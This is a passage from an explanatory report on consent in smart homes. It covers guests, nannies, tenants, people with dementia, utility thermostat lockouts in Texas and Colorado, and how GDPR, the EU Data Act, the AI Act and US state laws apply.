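Owners were much less willing to accommodate a cleaner than a friend, even though a friend who dislikes the device can go home early, while a cleaner who does so loses a day's pay. Many of those who answered "it depends" wanted to judge the other person's reason first, which gives the owner the final say on whether a worry is legitimate.

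Chiang, Khan and colleagues tested which aspects of consent matter most to people. Each participant read three short stories about a device that collected data on someone other than its owner, and rated how acceptable the data collection was from 1 to 7. They then learned one more fact, such as that the person had felt pressured or could not delete the data, and rated it again.

The average rating fell from 4.44 to 3.67. It fell most, by 1.4 points, when participants learned that someone had felt pressured, and by only 0.4 when they learned that the person could not choose the details of what the device recorded. Telling people about a device is therefore not enough if they have no real choice about being near it. But when asked directly, participants agreed most strongly that people should be informed.

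In the story closest to an ambient system, a newly married woman works from home in a corner of the living room, where her husband has recently set up a motion sensor. Before learning anything about consent, participants were fairly relaxed about this, and several commented that a motion sensor was harmless compared with a camera. After they learned about consent, the story's rating fell by 1.5 points, more than any other story's. It was the only story with a motion sensor and the only one about a couple, so the study can't separate the two effects. But participants evidently thought that a husband should still ask his wife first.

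Most participants (78%) said the device's owner was very responsible for getting consent. Participants disagreed about the manufacturer, which 102 considered very responsible and 115 considered not responsible at all.

Owners may understand other people's objections better than their behaviour suggests. Frik, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Who Cares?*, asked 761 Americans to imagine being either the owner of a device or someone whose data it collected, in a shared house, a friend's home, a holiday rental or a home with a domestic worker. The two groups did not differ significantly in how acceptable they found sharing that data. Acceptability depended most on who received the data and why.

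This is compatible with the reluctance in Cobb's survey, because an owner can agree that a practice is wrong without giving up the device's benefits, as switching it off would require. All these participants were also judging the collection or sharing of data. They were not asked in any of the stories whether the motion sensor in the living room could also turn down the heating.

### People who work in someone else's home

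For domestic workers, the home is a workplace, and the account holder is often their employer. *Bystanders' Privacy*, by Bernd, Abu-Salma and Frik, describes nannies as people who did not choose the devices around them and may not know about them. In another study, Abu-Salma, Choy and colleagues interviewed 25 American nannies and 16 parents who employed nannies. Most of the nannies were comfortable with their employers' smart speakers and televisions, which had nothing to do with the nannies. Their views on indoor cameras varied more, because the cameras were often there to watch them.

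A thermostat would probably seem harmless if it only controlled the heating. It would be more like a camera if a parent used its motion record to check when the nanny arrived. The nanny might reasonably have accepted the first use but not the second.

A worker's agreement to being watched can mean little, as *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) shows. It draws on interviews, averaging 74 minutes each, with 18 domestic workers in the UK about cameras and speakers with AI features. Several said they could not turn down a job over its cameras because they might lose their income, their visa or future placements. Employment contracts sometimes mentioned only "CCTV" or "security systems", terms that could cover a camera that detects crying and alerts the parents.

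One live-in worker described such a camera turning towards her while she held a crying baby. Other workers worried that employers would use the alerts to measure how fast workers responded. The system was meant to help parents look after a child, but it also produced evidence about the person they employed.

Systems that learn from household workers create another problem when the job ends. One worker found a predecessor's name still stored in the employer's system and wondered whether her own habits would remain there after she left. If a heating system learns from a live-in nanny for two years, her preferences may keep affecting the schedule long after she leaves, when she can no longer remove them.

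Some workers liked having a recording that could settle a dispute with a child or show that they had done their job, and some accepted hallway cameras when the employer had explained them clearly. The study doesn't show how common these experiences are. The researchers recruited people who regularly worked around AI devices and did not interview employers or inspect the devices.

### Tenants who could not opt out

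Tenants often live with devices that came with the property. *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024) surveyed 149 people, most of them in privately rented shared homes. For most device types, landlords owned or managed more than half of the devices reported.

Landlords sometimes install the devices after tenants have moved in. The Stranger's *The Latest Trend in Apartment Living Hits Seattle* (2019) describes a building whose managers taped notices to the doors saying they would install smart locks and thermostats within 24 to 48 hours. Tenants could not opt out. They could avoid the app by using the keypad and adjusting the thermostat by hand, but the landlord and the supplier, SmartRent, could still see some information from the devices.

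These tenants still controlled their own temperature, so they had lost little say over the system's actions. But they had no say over being sensed, and a wall control does not give occupants that choice.

### Proxy consent in dementia care

A person with dementia may be unable to understand what a sensor records or to remember agreeing to it. Someone else may then have to decide for them, which is called proxy consent. The proxy can choose what the person would have chosen, which requires knowing their values, or what is best for them now. These can conflict, as when a woman who guarded her privacy all her life might have refused a bedroom sensor, even though it could shorten the time she spends on the floor after a fall.

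In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult can make their own decisions. A diagnosis of dementia doesn't change this, because the test of capacity applies to a particular decision at a particular time. Someone may be unable to weigh up a contract for remote monitoring but still able to say that the room is too hot. Sons and daughters don't automatically have the power to consent for a parent. Without a formal power of attorney or a court-appointed deputy, those providing care must act in the person's best interests. They must consider the person's past and present wishes, and whether a less restrictive option would work.

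Proxies are often wrong about what the person would want. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients and their proxies separately answered questions about hypothetical medical treatments. The proxies predicted the patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. They may be more or less accurate about heating and sensors. A daughter may know her mother's taste in room temperature better than her views on resuscitation, but she may never have heard her mother's opinion of a device that learns when she uses the toilet.

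The proxy may also benefit from the decision. A daughter sleeps better if her phone will alert her when her mother falls, and a care home may need fewer staff at night. Neither is a bad motive, but both make it easier to believe the mother would have agreed. The proxy can't consent for anyone else, so a sensor in a shared bedroom needs a separate decision about the other resident.

Behaviour also becomes harder to interpret. If a woman who has always liked 19 °C starts turning the heating up to 25 °C, she may feel the cold more than she used to, or she may have forgotten that she has just turned it up, and even her daughter may not know which. The best response is usually to warm the room now, within safe limits, and keep the regular schedule unchanged until somebody has checked on her.

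A proxy's earlier agreement should not override a present objection either. If she repeatedly covers the sensor with a towel, she is objecting, even if she cannot explain what the sensor does. Her family may still decide that the risk of a fall is serious enough to keep the sensor, but they should treat this as a decision against her wishes and review it regularly. People with cognitive impairment can also take part much earlier, as they did in the kitchen design study described above.

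### Agreement given once

Most households consent in an app on the day somebody installs the device, and what they agree to depends on the defaults. Amazon's Alexa has "hunches", such as noticing at bedtime that a light is still on. In January 2021, Amazon first let Alexa act on hunches without asking, but only for customers who chose that option. Customers could also turn hunches off in the app. Apple's Home app and Samsung's SmartThings have mostly relied on automations that a user creates or switches on, which are closer to written rules than to inference. Google's learning thermostats, described above, go further and infer a schedule. They have separate settings for turning off learning and for turning off automatic changes when the home is empty.

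In all four systems, these choices are mainly in an app, which is available to the account holder and anyone they have given access. A setting that the account holder opts into can apply to their children by default.

In two American energy programmes, customers signed up to have their thermostats changed remotely to reduce demand for electricity, in return for a reward. The programmes did not infer what customers wanted, but they show what can happen long after somebody has agreed.

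In June 2021, the Houston television station KHOU reported that a mother in Deer Park, Texas, and her daughters, one of them three months old, had woken from an afternoon nap sweating. Their house had reached 78 °F (26 °C) after a programme called Smart Savers Texas raised the temperature during a three-hour "energy saving event". Customers had received a prize draw entry for enrolling. EnergyHub, which ran the programme, said that every participant had agreed to the terms and could opt out of any event.

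The family had formally consented and kept the right to override, but they couldn't use that right while they were asleep. The father told the station that he did not want anyone else controlling his things, and he then left the programme.

In Colorado, customers knew that their utility was controlling their thermostats but could not override it. On 30 August 2022, Xcel Energy locked the thermostats of about 22,000 households for several hours. Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning in his partner's home when it was about 90 °F (32 °C) outside, and found a message saying that the temperature was locked because of an energy emergency. Xcel told the Denver station KMGH that the programme was voluntary. Customers had received a $100 credit for joining and $25 a year afterwards. This was the first time in six years that they could not override the utility's changes.

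Xcel had a serious reason for the lock, since a power plant had failed during hot weather and blackouts would have left many more people without any cooling. A customer who understood this might well accept an occasional lock. But after six years of being able to override, people had come to expect that they always could, whatever the terms said. The household member who enrolled also could not have agreed on behalf of a visiting partner or a baby.

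Better agreements would not be hard to design. The programme could ask customers each spring whether they still wanted to take part, show a warning on the thermostat before an event, and state plainly whether an override would work. It could also exempt homes with a baby or a frail person from any lock. Some customers would drop out, leaving the utility with less demand to cut in an emergency.

### What the law covers

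The main European law on this kind of consent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK has its own version. The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of someone's wishes, given by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The act of turning on a lamp doesn't indicate agreement to anything about data. The regulation's introduction states, "Silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity should not therefore constitute consent."

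Companies do not always need consent, however. The GDPR gives five other legal bases for using personal data:

- carrying out a contract with the person
- meeting a legal obligation
- protecting someone's life
- performing a public task
- pursuing a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests do not outweigh

A thermostat maker can rely on its contract with the account holder to process his data, but it has no contract with his guest. To process her data, it would need her consent or another legal basis, most likely legitimate interest, which would give her the right to object. A fall alarm could rely on the need to protect life in an emergency, but that basis wouldn't cover the weekly report. Health data needs a further justification, such as explicit consent.

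Employers can seldom rely on consent, because a worker who fears for her job can't freely refuse. An employer that records who is at their desk will usually need a justification other than consent.

The GDPR does not apply to what individuals do in a purely personal or household activity, so it normally doesn't cover a father who looks at the motion record of his own living room. Manufacturers and developers who process the data still have to comply, according to Browne Jacobson's *Retailers, ICO and data protection compliance*. A family member can therefore have rights under the GDPR against a sensor company in another country but not against the relative who reads the log.

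The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published its final guidance for makers of connected consumer devices in June 2026. According to the ICO's *Setting out our expectations for the smart device industry* (2026), protective settings should be on by default, and consent should be specific, with a clear opt-in. The guidance covers speakers, doorbells, home hubs and domestic appliances. It doesn't cover smart meters or devices in enterprise and industrial settings, but the wider law still applies to them.

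A device with no screen can't display a request for consent, so the ICO's *How do we ensure our IoT products process information lawfully?* tells companies to ask elsewhere, such as in a companion app. This works for the person who has the app, but a visitor, who has the same rights under the GDPR as the owner, may never see the request. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) similarly criticizes privacy policies, which companies write for owners and not for people who have no choice about the device.

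The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives the user of a connected product access to the data it generates and lets them share that data with another company. A "user" is someone who owns the product or has a contractual right to use it. A tenant may qualify if the lease includes the thermostat, but a guest does not. The Act could help a tenant find out what the thermostat has recorded, but it doesn't give them a right to change its schedule.

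Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. An office can't use a camera to infer that someone is sad and brighten the lights in response, even if that person agreed to it. The Act distinguishes emotions from physical states such as tiredness, so a system that detects fatigue may fall outside the ban. Much of what happens in private homes may also fall outside it, because the Act's obligations for people who use AI don't apply to purely personal activities, so a nanny may get less protection than an office worker.

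In the United States, the rules vary by state. Illinois has one of the strictest laws, the Biometric Information Privacy Act. As Chiang, Khan and colleagues summarise it, before a private company takes biometric information, it must tell people in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get their written consent. This would matter for a voice assistant that recognised ten different people by their voices, as eight-year-old Henry wanted, but not for a thermostat with an ordinary motion sensor. California gives consumers a right to have businesses delete data collected from them, but a guest would first have to know which business to ask.

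Most of these laws govern the data and leave the action alone:

| Law | What it mainly controls | Does it reach the action? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | collecting, storing and learning from personal data | only fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects |
| EU Data Act | access to data from connected products | no |
| AI Act's ban on inferring emotions | inferences at work and in schools | indirectly, by ruling out the inference behind it |
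| Illinois biometric law | face scans, voiceprints and similar data | no |

Dimming a lamp is clearly not a "significant" decision under the GDPR. Locking someone out of their home might be, though the household exemption could still prevent a claim against the relative who set the rule. Limits on what a system may do to a room are more likely to come from other areas of law, such as tenancy agreements, workplace safety rules and the law on care.

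The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. In June 2026, the amendments were still before the Council, which represents the member states, and the Council's latest draft had dropped three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). An earlier draft had also dropped a change to the article on automated decisions, and the digital rights group EDRi welcomed that removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

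A new law can also have little effect inside the home. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao, 2026) compared 30 interviews from Jordan in 2022 with 28 from 2025, after the country passed a data protection law. The interviewees included household members, domestic workers, officials and activists. People had become more aware of privacy, but the law did not make clear how it applied in private homes. Some households that had once justified cameras on security grounds now justified them as legal. Many domestic workers in Jordan need their employer's written approval to change jobs, which made it hard for them to object.

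With help from the ACLU of Northern California, three current and former San Francisco tenants and a tenants' union have sued the landlord Equity Residential and SmartRent (*ACLU Sues San Francisco Landlords over AI-Powered Surveillance in Tenants' Homes*). They argue that compulsory smart locks and sensors violate the right to privacy in California's constitution, which doesn't depend on whether somebody clicked "agree". The systems can include connected thermostats, but the claim is about surveillance, so a victory could let tenants refuse the monitoring without settling who may control the heating.
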